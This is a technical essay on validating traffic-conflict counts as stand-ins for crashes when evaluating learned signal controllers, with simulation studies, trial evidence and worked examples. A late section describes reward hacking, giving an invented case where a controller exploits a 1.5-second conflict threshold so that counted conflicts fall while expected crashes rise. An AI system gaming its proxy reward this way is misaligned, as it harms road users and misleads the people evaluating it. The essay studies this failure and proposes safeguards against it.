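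His example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the second condition is. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer have the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. A conflict threshold should likewise be loose enough that encounters outside it almost never become crashes, but strict enough that those inside it are equally dangerous under both controllers. Loosening the threshold leaves out fewer dangerous encounters but usually makes it harder to keep the danger equal under both controllers.

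Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, evidence that a change in conflicts predicts a change in crashes when engineers add a turning lane doesn't show that it also does when a learned controller takes over the signal timing.

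Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's definition may support only a limited claim. Prentice asked for a qualitative link because a quantitative one would be harder to apply, but a controller study usually needs a quantitative one. For example, to show that a controller raises injury crashes by no more than 10%, an evaluator has to know how large a change in crashes goes with a given change in conflicts.

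*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* later described the conditions as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

### A surrogate that pointed the wrong way

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress those beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Researchers first checked whether one of three drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats. One did for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and they randomly assigned those patients to that drug or a placebo.

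Every patient in the trial's comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo had entered it because a drug had improved the surrogate. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gave results after an average follow-up of ten months: 56 of 730 patients taking either drug had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, as summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

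Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, which uses these drugs as an example, defines it as a situation in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though better surrogate values generally go with better outcomes.

The biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways this can happen, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns into questions for researchers. All three apply to traffic signals:

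- The treatment may affect the outcome directly. A controller with long reds might reduce vehicle conflicts while more pedestrians cross against the signal, and a system that tracks only vehicles would miss the added danger.
- Something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Traffic volume raises conflicts and crashes together, so the two can be correlated across junctions even if removing conflicts prevents few crashes.
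- The treatment may change the surrogate in cases where the surrogate has little effect on the outcome. A controller might remove conflicts between cars creeping forward in a queue, while most injuries come from fast crossing encounters.

Meeting Prentice's conditions doesn't rule out the second problem. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's statistical model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

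### How an encounter becomes a crash

The causal model that Davis and colleagues published in 2011 helps show where these problems arise on the road. It has three parts. The background conditions include the vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and the driver's reaction time. The evasive action is the driver's response, such as braking at a certain strength. Together these determine the outcome, a crash or a miss.

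The model sorts encounters by the weakest evasive action that would prevent a crash. Some encounters need no action, some need gentle braking, some need hard braking, and in some a crash is unavoidable. The overall probability of a crash is then

sum over all groups of (probability of the group × probability that the action is too weak for it)

A "close encounter" is one in which the driver avoided a crash but the next weaker action would have failed. For each group in which a crash is avoidable, the crash-to-conflict ratio is

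probability that the action is too weak / probability that it is just strong enough

Suppose 10,000 encounters need at least firm braking. Five drivers brake too gently and crash, 6,000 brake firmly and have close encounters, and the other 3,995 brake harder than necessary. That is one crash per 1,200 close encounters. Now suppose a new controller changes the lights at moments drivers don't expect, and ten brake too gently instead of five. Crashes double, but the number of close encounters could stay at 6,000. In that case, a camera system that counted every close encounter correctly would find no difference between the controllers.

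Situations in which no evasive action can prevent a crash are even worse for an evaluator, because they produce crashes but no close encounters. For example, a driver who enters several seconds after the light turns red might leave cross traffic no time to respond.

The model assumes that a stronger evasive action never causes a crash that a weaker one would have avoided. This assumption can fail at traffic signals, where a driver who brakes hard for a yellow light avoids cross traffic but may be hit from behind. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) includes a category for drivers who crash only if they take evasive action. It also argues that field studies can't fully observe the background conditions that Davis and colleagues' ratio requires. Without further assumptions, data on what drivers did and what happened can't show what would have happened if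 they had acted differently, and researchers can sometimes only put bounds on the answer.

### Fewer conflicts but more crashes

Applied to several types of conflict, the relationship becomes

expected crashes = sum over types of (conflicts of that type × crash-to-conflict ratio for that type)

A controller can change the conflict counts, the ratios or both. The table uses invented numbers for a case in which only the counts change.

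| | Old controller | New controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end conflicts | 1,000 | 700 |
| Crossing conflicts | 100 | 180 |
| All conflicts | 1,100 | 880 |
| Expected rear-end crashes (1 per 50,000 conflicts) | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Expected crossing crashes (1 per 5,000 conflicts) | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| All expected crashes | 0.040 | 0.050 |

Total conflicts fall by 20%, but expected crashes rise by 25%. The new controller removes 300 rear-end conflicts and adds 80 crossing conflicts, so expected crashes rise if a crossing conflict is more than 300 / 80 = 3.75 times as likely as a rear-end conflict to become a crash. Here it is ten times as likely. An evaluator who wants only the direction of the change therefore doesn't need the exact crash probability for either type of conflict, as long as the evidence shows that the crossing probability divided by the rear-end probability is clearly above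 or below 3.75.

Counting each type of conflict separately would reveal this reversal, but not a change in the ratio of crashes to conflicts. Suppose crossing conflicts stay at 100 and rear-end conflicts still fall to 700, but surprised drivers now have one crash per 30,000 rear-end conflicts instead of one per 50,000. Expected rear-end crashes would rise from 0.020 to 0.023, even though no type of conflict has increased.

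### Signal changes that traded one crash type for another

Red-light cameras are the best-measured example of such a trade. They deter drivers from entering the intersection late, but some drivers stop abruptly to avoid a fine. FHWA's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covered 132 sites in seven US jurisdictions and used Empirical Bayes to estimate how many crashes those sites would have had without cameras.

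| | Expected without cameras | Recorded with cameras | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-angle crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −24.6% |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +14.9% |
| Right-angle crashes with a definite injury | 351 | 296 | −15.7% |
| Rear-end crashes with a definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24.0% |

Right-angle and rear-end crashes together went from 4,063 to 4,059, so a simple total would have shown almost no effect. But the estimated cost of all crashes fell by 8.9%, because right-angle crashes tend to do more harm. About 23% of the expected right-angle crashes involved a definite injury, compared with 5% of the rear-end ones.

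A count of all conflicts would probably have made the cameras look harmful. Suppose rear-end conflicts made up 94% of the total, as in the federal simulation of 83 junctions, and crossing conflicts made up the other 6%. If each type of conflict had changed by the same percentage as the matching type of crash, total conflicts would have risen by about 12.5%.

The pattern has held up in later research. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 35 studies. If no vehicles had automatic emergency braking, red light cameras would be associated with a 21% increase in rear-end crashes, but a 7% decrease in crashes overall and a decrease of about a fifth in injury crashes.

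Changes to left-turn signals are closer to what a learned controller might do. FHWA's *Safety Evaluation of Protected Left-Turn Phasing on Pedestrian Safety* (2018) cites a 2011 study of junctions that added a protected left-turn phase. Crashes between left-turning and oncoming vehicles fell by about 14%, while rear-end crashes rose by 7.5%. The rear-end increase is less certain because CMF Clearinghouse's *Change permissive left-turn phasing to protected/permissive* gives it a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval starts just above zero.

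These directions match those in the earlier federal simulation of protected left turns, although that simulation recorded more conflicts in total with the protected phase at a threshold of 1.5 seconds. FHWA's analysis of real crashes in Chicago, New York and Toronto found a 5.8% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles and no significant change in vehicle crashes overall. The simulation exaggerated the size of the effects, partly because it tested full protection, while most of the real junctions also kept a permissive period. Even so, its separate conflict counts were more informative than the total.

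Pedestrian crashes in the three cities rose by an estimated 9%, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. At junctions with more than about 5,500 pedestrians a day, the estimate was a reduction instead. A vehicle-only conflict count couldn't have detected either effect.

### How drivers and pedestrians adapt

Rear-end crashes at red-light camera sites rose because drivers changed how they responded to a yellow. A learned controller could also change drivers' behaviour. Regular users of a junction learn roughly how long a green lasts and which movement goes next. That knowledge is less useful if the controller can choose any phase and end a green whenever it expects that to reduce delay.

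Swedish researchers cited by Davis and colleagues proposed that severe conflicts arise when a road user's expectations don't match what happens. If so, unpredictable signal timing could increase both the number of severe conflicts and the share that become crashes. A driver who expects the car ahead to continue through the junction will react later when it stops.

After a few weeks of unexpected yellows, some drivers may approach more slowly or leave larger gaps, which would reduce the danger. Others may speed up to avoid an early red. The evidence from cameras and left-turn phases doesn't show which response would dominate under a learned controller, and the balance may shift over time. The crash-to-conflict ratio could therefore differ between the first month and a year later.

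A controller that serves the heaviest traffic first may make pedestrians wait longer, and some will cross on red. FHWA offers two explanations, which it calls speculative, for the apparent increase in pedestrian crashes at quieter crossings. Pedestrians may ignore the "don't walk" signal while left-turning traffic has its protected phase, or drivers may keep turning at speed just after that phase ends, when pedestrians have started to cross. Either would lead to dangerous encounters that few vehicle-based measures include.

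Automatic emergency braking is also becoming more common. More than 28% of the US fleet has had it since 2023, and IIHS estimates that the increase in rear-end crashes at camera sites would shrink from 21% to 14% if every vehicle had it. If drivers stop as abruptly as before, fewer of the resulting rear-end conflicts become crashes. A ratio from older studies would then overstate the danger of rear-end conflicts relative to crossing ones.

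### The case for weighted counts

Defenders of conflict studies can fairly reply that the reversal in the table comes from adding different kinds of events together. Crash totals have the same weakness, as the red-light camera example showed. The U.S. Department of Transportation developed separate crash costs for each type of collision because comparing crash frequencies can mislead when a treatment reduces one type and increases another. Evaluators can likewise weight each type of conflict separately.

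A spreadsheet tool from the Virginia Transportation Research Council helps engineers choose a left-turn phase for each time of day. It predicts the number of left-turn conflicts per 100 turning vehicles, then converts conflicts into an hourly crash risk. The tool covers only left-turn conflicts, so a fall in harmless rear-end events can't offset a rise in dangerous turns in its results. For the same reason, it can't show how the chosen phase affects rear-end crashes.

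Other researchers weight conflicts by severity. A Canadian study by CAA (2025), the national motoring association, recorded 616,854 near misses and graded them by the kinetic energy of the potential impact. Its "critical" grade corresponds to at least an 85% chance of serious injury. Such a grade captures how bad a collision would be, but an evaluator also needs to know how likely the collision was. The appropriate weight is the product of the two:

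expected harm = sum over types of (conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio × average harm per crash)

The reversal in the invented example is larger when injury severity is taken into account. The expected figures at the camera sites imply that 5.2% of rear-end crashes and 22.8% of crossing crashes cause a definite injury. If those rates apply, expected crashes with a definite injury rise by about 60%, even though total conflicts fall by 20%.

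The strongest evidence for surrogate measures comes from studies that track both conflicts and crashes before and after the same change. In one evaluation of longer left-turn bays, a model based on crash records estimated a 56.2% reduction in collisions, and an extreme value model based on conflicts estimated 63.9%. This comparison is much more relevant than a correlation between conflicts and crashes across junctions. But lengthening a turning bay is a physical change with a very large effect, and the two estimates still differed by 7.7 percentage points, which is at least as large as many plausible effects of a signal controller.

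### What an evaluator can check

A fall in conflicts implies a fall in crashes if three conditions hold. The counted conflict types must cover every kind of crash that the controller could plausibly affect. The ratio of crashes to conflicts for each type must not rise under the new controller. And if some types increase while others decrease, the evaluator must know their relative ratios well enough to tell which change affects crashes more. Training a controller to reduce the counted conflicts makes the first two conditions less likely to hold.

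Video can directly test part of the assumption that the ratio of crashes to conflicts stays constant under a new controller. An evaluator can count pedestrian and vehicle conflicts by type, along with red-light running and crossings against the signal, and compare speeds, likely impact severity, and how soon and how hard drivers brake within each type. If drivers brake later under the new controller, a constant ratio is hard to defend. If these patterns are the same under both controllers, a constant ratio is more plausible but still unproven, because video of successful stops shows little about the few drivers who never react.

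In principle, an analyst can test Prentice's second condition by fitting a model of crashes with both conflicts and the controller as predictors, then checking whether the controller still matters after accounting for conflicts. But this test needs a lot of crash data. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in crashes per conflict would require about 430 crashes under the old controller and 520 under the new one, even with perfect conflict counts. An evaluator with that many crashes could compare the controllers directly. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that researchers can check using only observed data, but any check that depends on crashes will be weak at a handful of junctions.

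Pooling data from many past signal changes is more promising. Researchers would calculate the percentage change in conflicts and in crashes, by type, for each signal change, then test how well the change in conflicts predicts the change in crashes across the pool. Medical researchers test surrogate outcomes in a similar way across clinical trials. The result would apply most reliably to signal changes like those in the pool, so the pool would need to include learned controllers, or at least controllers that vary their timing in similar ways.

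Until such data exist, an evaluator can calculate how much the ratios of crashes to conflicts would have to rise to cancel the apparent benefit. If every type of conflict falls by 30%, crashes still fall unless crashes per conflict rise by about 43% (1 / 0.7 − 1) or more. If every type falls by only 5%, a rise of just over 5% would cancel the benefit, and video alone is very unlikely to rule out a rise that small.

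## Controllers trained and tested on simulated conflicts

A controller that learns by trial and error would make dangerous mistakes on a real street, so researchers train it in a microsimulation, which models each vehicle individually using rules for driver behaviour. Simulation also supplies thousands of hours of traffic on demand. But most researchers train and test a controller in the same simulator, so an error in the simulator can affect what the controller learns and also keep the test from revealing the problem.

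Controllers with a safety objective usually go through these steps:

1. The simulator moves the vehicles while the controller sets the lights.
2. Software scores the safety of the resulting traffic. It either finds conflicts in the vehicles' paths, as SSAM does, or predicts conflicts or crash risk from quantities such as traffic volume and queue length.
3. The score enters the reward, alone or combined with delay.
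4. After training, researchers run the learned controller and an older one, preferably actuated, on the same simulated traffic and compare them. They often use the safety score from step 2 again.

### One junction in four simulators

The Federal Highway Administration modelled five junctions in four simulators, keeping the models as identical as it could, then counted conflicts with a time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds or less. The table shows results from single runs for a junction near Atlanta.

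| Simulator | Morning peak | Midday peak | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VISSIM | 85 | 84 | −1% |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 222 | −18% |
| PARAMICS | 427 | 209 | −51% |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 1,359 | −38% |

(One description of the AIMSUN morning run gives 217 conflicts, which would turn its change into a 2% rise.)

In the morning, TEXAS produced about 26 times as many conflicts as VISSIM, although fewer vehicles got through its version of the junction. This ratio doesn't seem to be constant, so it may not cancel out when two controllers are compared. All four simulators were given the same change in traffic between morning and midday, but the number of conflicts barely changed in one and halved in another. Some of that difference is chance, since each count comes from a single run, but chance alone would very rarely halve a count of 427. A new controller also changes the traffic, so its apparent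 safety benefit could depend heavily on the simulator.

The simulators also produced different kinds of conflict. At a junction in Detroit, VISSIM produced no crossing conflicts in the morning peak, while the other three did. A controller trained in that VISSIM model would receive no reward for preventing crossing conflicts. At the same junction, the average change in speed that a collision would cause was 8 feet per second in VISSIM and 15 in AIMSUN.

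The researchers deliberately left the simulators uncalibrated, and the makers of TEXAS were already making changes that would reduce its count. The exact gaps are probably out of date, but the reasons for them still matter. All four programs produced crashes, although the researchers had assumed that the driving rules would prevent them. Some were between vehicles that drove straight through each other. In VISSIM, the way a modeller draws the connections between lanes can create such crashes.

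These virtual crashes come from modelling errors and have little to do with the mistakes that real drivers make. A simulated driver normally watches the road, notices the signal and obeys it. It also doesn't form expectations about when the light will change, so an unpredictable controller can't surprise it. If a learned controller made real drivers react later, and more conflicts ended in crashes as a result, an ordinary simulation couldn't show it.

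### What calibration can repair

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's settings, such as the speeds drivers prefer and the gaps they leave, until its output matches observations from the street. Essa (2021), in *Real-time Safety and Mobility Optimization of Traffic Signals in a Connected-vehicle Environment*, tested its effect using 54 hours of video from six approaches at two junctions. The rear-end conflicts that SSAM found in VISSIM's output differed from those in the video by an average of 86.5% before calibration and 54.7% after.

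Essa got better results when he predicted conflicts with a statistical model fitted to real video instead of counting simulated near misses. The model took only traffic volume, queues and arrival patterns from VISSIM. The error was 28.9% before calibration and 19.1% after. Using the simulator this way makes sense because simulators reproduce queues better than they reproduce the last second before a driver brakes. However, a controller can affect the predicted conflicts only through the model's inputs, so if it causes harder braking without changing them, the prediction stays the same.

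An average error of 19% distorts a comparison between two controllers unless the error is the same under both. Suppose a new controller cuts actual conflicts from 100 to 90, but the simulation overestimates them by 19% under the old controller and only 5% under the new one. The simulated counts are then 119 and 94.5, a reduction of 21% instead of 10%. Calibrating to video of the existing signals can't rule this out. A stronger check is to calibrate with video from one signal plan and then predict the conflicts under a different plan at the same junction.

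Calibration also can't add behaviour that the simulation's driving rules leave out, such as drivers looking at their phones, even if an analyst adjusts following distances until the total number of conflicts is right.

### Rewards from predicted conflicts and crash risk

Essa's predictive model supplies the reward for a controller that he and Tarek Sayed, his supervisor at the University of British Columbia, published in 2020. According to Essa's thesis of the same title, the video behind the model came from six locations in two Canadian cities, and tests on two American corridors confirmed that it could be transferred. The most complete version of the model is

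expected conflicts = V^1.239 × e^(−1.624 + 0.294A − 0.828P + 0.119S)

The equation predicts the number of rear-end conflicts in one lane during one signal cycle. V is the number of vehicles, A grows with the size and duration of the queue, P is higher when more vehicles arrive on green, and S describes how fast the queue spreads. If better timing raises P from 0.8 to 1.2 and nothing else changes, predicted conflicts fall by 28%.

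At each step, the controller either extends the current green or switches to another phase. Its reward is minus the total number of predicted conflicts over all lanes, with no separate term for delay. Essa reports these changes compared with actuated control, for simulated traffic between 9 am and 6 pm:

| | First junction | Second junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted rear-end conflicts | −49% | −37% |
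| Total delay | −12% | −23% |
| Number of stops | −47% | −27% |
| 95th-percentile queue length | −51% | −28% |

The conflict figures come from the same model that supplied the reward, so they mainly show that training worked. The fall in stops is more informative because the controller wasn't directly rewarded for it, and fewer stops mean fewer chances for a car to be hit from behind while stopping. But stops are closely related to the queues and arrivals on green that the model uses to predict conflicts, so the fall in stops is only partly independent evidence.

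A controller might also learn to exploit quirks in the model. Suppose 20 vehicles pass in two short cycles of 10 instead of one long cycle, with A, P and S unchanged. Because the exponent on V is above 1, the formula predicts 15% fewer conflicts. Essa also fitted a simpler version using only volume and queue size, in which the exponent on volume is 0.706, and it predicts 23% more. Real queues would also change with the cycle length, so neither figure is a forecast. But one model would favor switching more often and the other less often, although both were fitted to the same video, and the switching rate affects how many yellow lights drivers face.

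The controller covers only rear-end conflicts. Essa lists other conflict types, other road users and the conversion of conflicts into crashes as future work.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) describes another controller from British Columbia, which uses crash risk instead. An extreme value model estimates the risk in each signal cycle from traffic volume, queue size and arrivals on green, so it is sensitive to much the same features of traffic as Essa's. Researchers trained the controller for 500 simulated runs with randomly varied traffic, using one of two rewards. One was the estimated risk of a collision, and the other was the return level, which also distinguishes between cycles whose estimated collision risk is zero, so the controller can learn from every cycle.

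The table shows how many cycles had any estimated risk of a collision.

| | Actuated control | Rewarded for low collision risk | Rewarded for low return level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First junction | 103 | 18 | 13 |
| Second junction | 139 | 22 | 29 |

These are reductions of 79% to 87%. The version rewarded for low collision risk was tested on the same measure it was trained to improve. The other, rewarded for a low return level, was tested on a slightly different measure, but both measures come from the same fitted distribution, so an error in that distribution would affect both. A small change in the shape of the fitted tail could also change whether many cycles are classified as having no risk or some risk.

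The choice of reward mattered more for traffic flow. Rewarding low collision risk cut stops by 32% and travel time by 16%, while rewarding a low return level cut them by 10% and 7%.

The model relied on video recorded at two junctions in Surrey in 2012. The controller ran only in simulation, and the evaluation didn't compare its estimates of crash risk with actual crashes. The controller needs connected vehicles, which transmit their positions and speeds. When half the vehicles were connected, estimated crash risk fell by 43% to 45%. The U.S. Department of Transportation warns that there may be no significant benefit when fewer than 20% are connected.

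Reyad (2025), in *Advancing intersection safety with adaptive traffic signal control in evolving connected autonomous vehicle networks*, extends this design. Reyad first develops a single-junction controller rewarded with the return level, then one that balances crash risk against mobility. The thesis also covers two systems for a corridor of three junctions, one in which each junction makes its own decisions and one with centralised control. Reyad found that safety improved substantially while mobility stayed the same or improved. The corridor matters because the timing at one junction determines when groups of cars reach the next. But the reward still comes from extreme value models, so adding junctions doesn't make the estimate of crash risk more certain.

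### Rewards from crash records, traffic rules and injury costs

Gong, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections*, measured safety at a simulated Florida junction with a model they had calibrated to predict crash risk from current traffic, rather than with conflicts. The controller learned to improve safety and efficiency together, and it did better on both than the local authority's timings. The team also extracted simple rules from the trained policy that ordinary controllers could follow. An engineer can inspect such rules before using them, which is harder with a neural network.

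This approach has the most direct link to real crashes, but it depends on the quality of the crash data. Du, Ye and colleagues object in *SafeLight* (2023) that it needs detailed, labelled crash records for the study area, which most roads don't have. If those labels come from police files, a controller may learn to avoid the conditions that precede reported crashes but not those that precede unreported ones. The safety result also came from the crash model, so the test doesn't show whether the model still works under a controller trained to score well on it.

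Du and colleagues wanted to count collisions, so they raised the probability that a driver in the simulator SUMO ignores a conflicting vehicle already inside the junction. They then gave the controller rules based on official guidelines for left turns. One rule treats a left turn through gaps in oncoming traffic as unsafe if the oncoming traffic's 85th-percentile speed is above 45 mph.

The paper tests several ways of using the rules. One version checks each action the controller chooses and turns the left-turn signal red if the turn is unsafe under the rules. Another leaves the choice to the controller but reduces its reward when its preferences differ from the safe action. The table shows averages over ten runs at an invented junction.

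| Controller | Delay compared with fixed-time | Collisions per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-time | – | 7.0 |
| Learned, no safety rules | −61% | 24.5 |
| Learned, using the method of Gong and colleagues | −7% | 7.3 |
| Learned, rules block unsafe turns | −39% | 0.2 |
| Learned, rules enter the reward | −39% | 0.0 |

The learned controller with no safety rules had by far the least delay and 3.5 times as many collisions as fixed-time control. This is a useful warning about controllers trained only to reduce delay, though the ratio depends on how careless Du and colleagues made the simulated drivers. An actuated controller would have been a fairer comparison than a fixed-time one.

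Unlike the British Columbian studies, this one did not test the controller on its own reward, since training penalised departures from the rules and the test counted collisions. But the simulated drivers made mainly one kind of mistake, and the rules were well suited to preventing its consequences. The result is therefore little evidence of how the controller would handle drivers who brake late for a yellow. By the rule of three, zero collisions in ten runs is also compatible with a true average of up to 0.3 per run, so the last two rows of the table are effectively tied.

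Another test used a model of a real junction in Cologne with real traffic volumes. In that test, blocking unsafe turns cut collisions by 86% compared with the learned controller without rules. The study didn't use crash records from either place.

Two studies from Melbourne assign a cost to each conflict so that the controller can weigh it against delay. Chan, Nassir and colleagues simulated a junction in Carlton under randomly chosen signal timings and used SSAM to find the conflicts (*Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model (RECOSAM)*, 2025). Because SSAM is too slow for live decisions, they trained a model to predict the cost of conflicts directly from traffic demand and the proposed timing, then built it into a reinforcement-learning controller. Their results suggest that longer protected phases for right turns, which cross oncoming traffic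 in Australia, may reduce risk, but that too much protection wastes green time and increases congestion.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to pedestrians. Its controller learns to predict outcomes but doesn't learn a policy by trial and error. Before each cycle, it evaluates more than 260,000 possible timings and picks one according to stated priorities. The researchers argue that this makes the trade-off between safety and delay visible, whereas using a single reward leaves it implicit in the reward's weights. Their case study found significant reductions in risk for pedestrians and vehicles, with a moderate increase in delay.

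The price of a conflict with a pedestrian depends partly on speed. For a 46-year-old, the study's formula gives a risk of serious or fatal injury of about 8% at 25 km/h and 37% at 50 km/h. It also depends on the chance that the conflict becomes a crash:

crash probability = e^(−TTC / 0.5)

The formula gives a crash probability of 14% for a TTC of 1 second and 5% for 1.5 seconds. The researchers chose the constant 0.5 with drivers' reaction time in mind and didn't fit it to crashes. These probabilities seem far too high. The federal test of 83 junctions found about 20,000 simulated conflicts per insurance claim, counting conflicts with a TTC of up to 1.5 seconds. The formula gives each of those conflicts at least a 1 in 20 chance of a crash, about 1,000 times the rate of claims. An error of that size could cancel out when two signal timings are ranked by safety alone, but not when a controller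 weighs the dollar cost of crashes against delay.

A June 2026 preprint, *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Optimization in Work Zone Environments*, applies a safety reward to a junction with a lane closure 200 feet upstream. The reward penalises long queues, stop-and-go traffic and risky merging, and favours speed. The researchers trained several policies with different weights. The best one let through 24.6% more cars than the default timing and had the lowest merging risk, which was again part of the reward. Choosing the best of several policies by the same measures used to report its performance adds a further bias, because its results are probably partly due to luck.

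The simulated drivers also merged according to fixed rules. Drivers within 170 feet of the closure slowed to 20 feet per second and took turns, and any driver still in the closed lane within 20 feet had to merge. Real drivers are less cooperative, and a controller that feeds traffic into such a merge at the ideal rate may depend on drivers taking turns.

The table compares what the controllers optimised with what the researchers tested.

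| Study | Safety part of the objective | Safety result in the test | Real-world data behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essa | Predicted rear-end conflicts | Same measure | Traffic video |
| U.S. Department of Transportation | Collision risk or return level | Collision risk | Traffic video from 2012 |
| Reyad | Extreme value crash risk | Crash risk | Traffic video and other traffic data |
| Gong and colleagues | Predicted crash risk | Same measure | Local traffic and crash data |
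| Du and colleagues | Left-turn safety rules | Simulated collisions | Traffic volumes in Cologne |
| Chan, Nassir and colleagues | Predicted cost of conflicts | Simulated safety risk | Simulator calibrated to a Melbourne junction |
| Chan, Zhang and colleagues | Predicted cost of conflicts | Simulated safety risk | Melbourne junction layout, Australian crash costs |
| *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model* | Merging risk and stop-and-go traffic | Same measures | None for the safety result |

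All of these results come from simulation. None is a count of conflicts or crashes on a street that the learned controller was running.

### Studies that report only delay

Many new controllers still have no safety objective or safety test. Alsaqabi, for example, measured standard efficiency outcomes and used a 3-second yellow and a fixed phase order for every controller. These fixed settings remove some ways a learned controller could cause harm, but they do not limit how often the light turns yellow in front of a fast group of cars.

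Kwesiga and colleagues compared their learned controller with a good actuated one, which had timings optimised for each traffic pattern and the same minimum greens and clearance times. But the junction was hypothetical, had no right turns and used SUMO's default driver settings. On one unfamiliar traffic pattern, the learned controller made drivers in two quiet left-turn lanes wait slightly longer than under actuated control, because a lane with 60 vehicles an hour contributes little to total delay. If long waits tempt drivers to run red lights, delay figures alone won't measure the added risk.

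Less delay often means fewer stops, but evidence from an adaptive system called Kadence suggests that more efficient controllers aren't automatically safer. Kadence's more efficient timings didn't always produce fewer simulated conflicts than timings optimised in advance, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *More efficient adaptive signal timing settings* (2020). The extra collisions under the delay-only controller in *SafeLight* support the same conclusion.

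### How training can break the link with crashes

Adding conflicts to the reward solves one problem but creates another, which machine learning researchers call reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward but poorly on what its designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to an existing way of behaving, the base policy. A stand-in reward, or proxy, is reasonable if it correlates with the true objective under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a worse result on the true objective than the base policy did.

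One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, but when a system optimised average speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. For a signal controller, the base policy would be actuated control, the proxy would be conflicts and the true objective would be fewer injuries.

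Training a controller on simulated conflicts differs from the surrogate paradox in medicine because training searches for ways to improve the surrogate, which a drug does not do. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) varied the size, training time and other resources of learning systems in four environments, including traffic control. They found that more powerful systems often scored higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective. A controller that can only extend or end a green has less room to exploit a flawed reward than one that can choose among 260,000 timings.

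A conflict threshold in the reward is an obvious weakness. Suppose the reward combines delay with a penalty for every event with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. An event at 1.6 seconds carries no penalty, so the controller can reduce delay by switching more often, as long as it picks moments when the following drivers are just far enough apart to stay above 1.5 seconds. The daily numbers below are invented.

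| | Old controller | New controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events with a TTC of 1.0–1.5 s | 100 | 40 |
| Events with a TTC of 1.5–2.0 s | 200 | 400 |
| Expected crashes per 100 days | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The last row assumes that one in 20,000 of the closer events and one in 40,000 of the others become crashes. Counted conflicts fall by 60%, but expected crashes rise by 20%. The old controller may consistently have produced about two events just above the threshold for each one below it, so the count of closer events was a good guide to total risk. Training broke that pattern because it rewarded the controller for breaking it. A published total of conflicts would show only the 60% fall.

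A reward that declines smoothly with TTC removes the sudden jump at 1.5 seconds, but which controller scores better then depends on how steep the curve is. With the Melbourne formula, and each event placed in the middle of its range, the new controller's total risk is about 8% higher than the old one's, so training would discourage it. If the 0.5 in the formula were 0.3, the new controller's total would be 16% lower than the old one's, and training would favour it even though it is more dangerous.

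Predictive models have a similar weakness. Researchers fit them to traffic under existing signals, but a learned controller may produce combinations of queues, cycle lengths and arrivals that were not in the original video. If the model underestimates the risk of one of these combinations, training will steer the controller towards it.

Some reductions in simulated conflicts may reflect real safety gains. A controller that lets more cars arrive on green, for example, probably prevents some rear-end crashes. But researchers can't tell from the size of the improvement in the reward whether a controller has done this or found a loophole.

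### Ways to make the test harder to game

The simplest safeguard is to test the controller on measures that were not used in training. In the invented example, counting events up to 2.0 seconds would expose the problem, because the total rises from 300 to 440. A controller trained on rear-end TTC could also be tested on post-encroachment time (PET) between crossing vehicles, hard braking, the number of vehicles caught by a yellow light, and pedestrian conflicts. The measures should differ as much as possible, since a slightly different version of the reward is likely to share its flaws. They must also stay out of training permanently. If researchers adjust the controller because of a poor PET result and then test it on PET again, PET has become part of the training.

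Held-out measures can't correct an error in the simulator. In the Detroit model that produced no crossing conflicts, a PET test of crossing vehicles would have had almost nothing to measure under any controller.

Hard constraints instead forbid certain actions whatever the reward. Kwesiga and colleagues forbid ending a green before its minimum time, and Du and colleagues forbid unsafe left turns. A constraint prevents only the actions it covers. Du and colleagues' rules did not cover clearance times, and all the collisions that remained involved a yellow light. In one case, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car entered on yellow and was still in the junction when the signal turned red.

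Constraints can also have thresholds of their own. For example, a rule that forbids a turn when oncoming traffic exceeds 45 mph allows it at 44 mph. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a good reward to designing good constraints. That is fair, but the move is often worthwhile for traffic signals because engineers know much more about safe clearance times than about the number of crashes per conflict.

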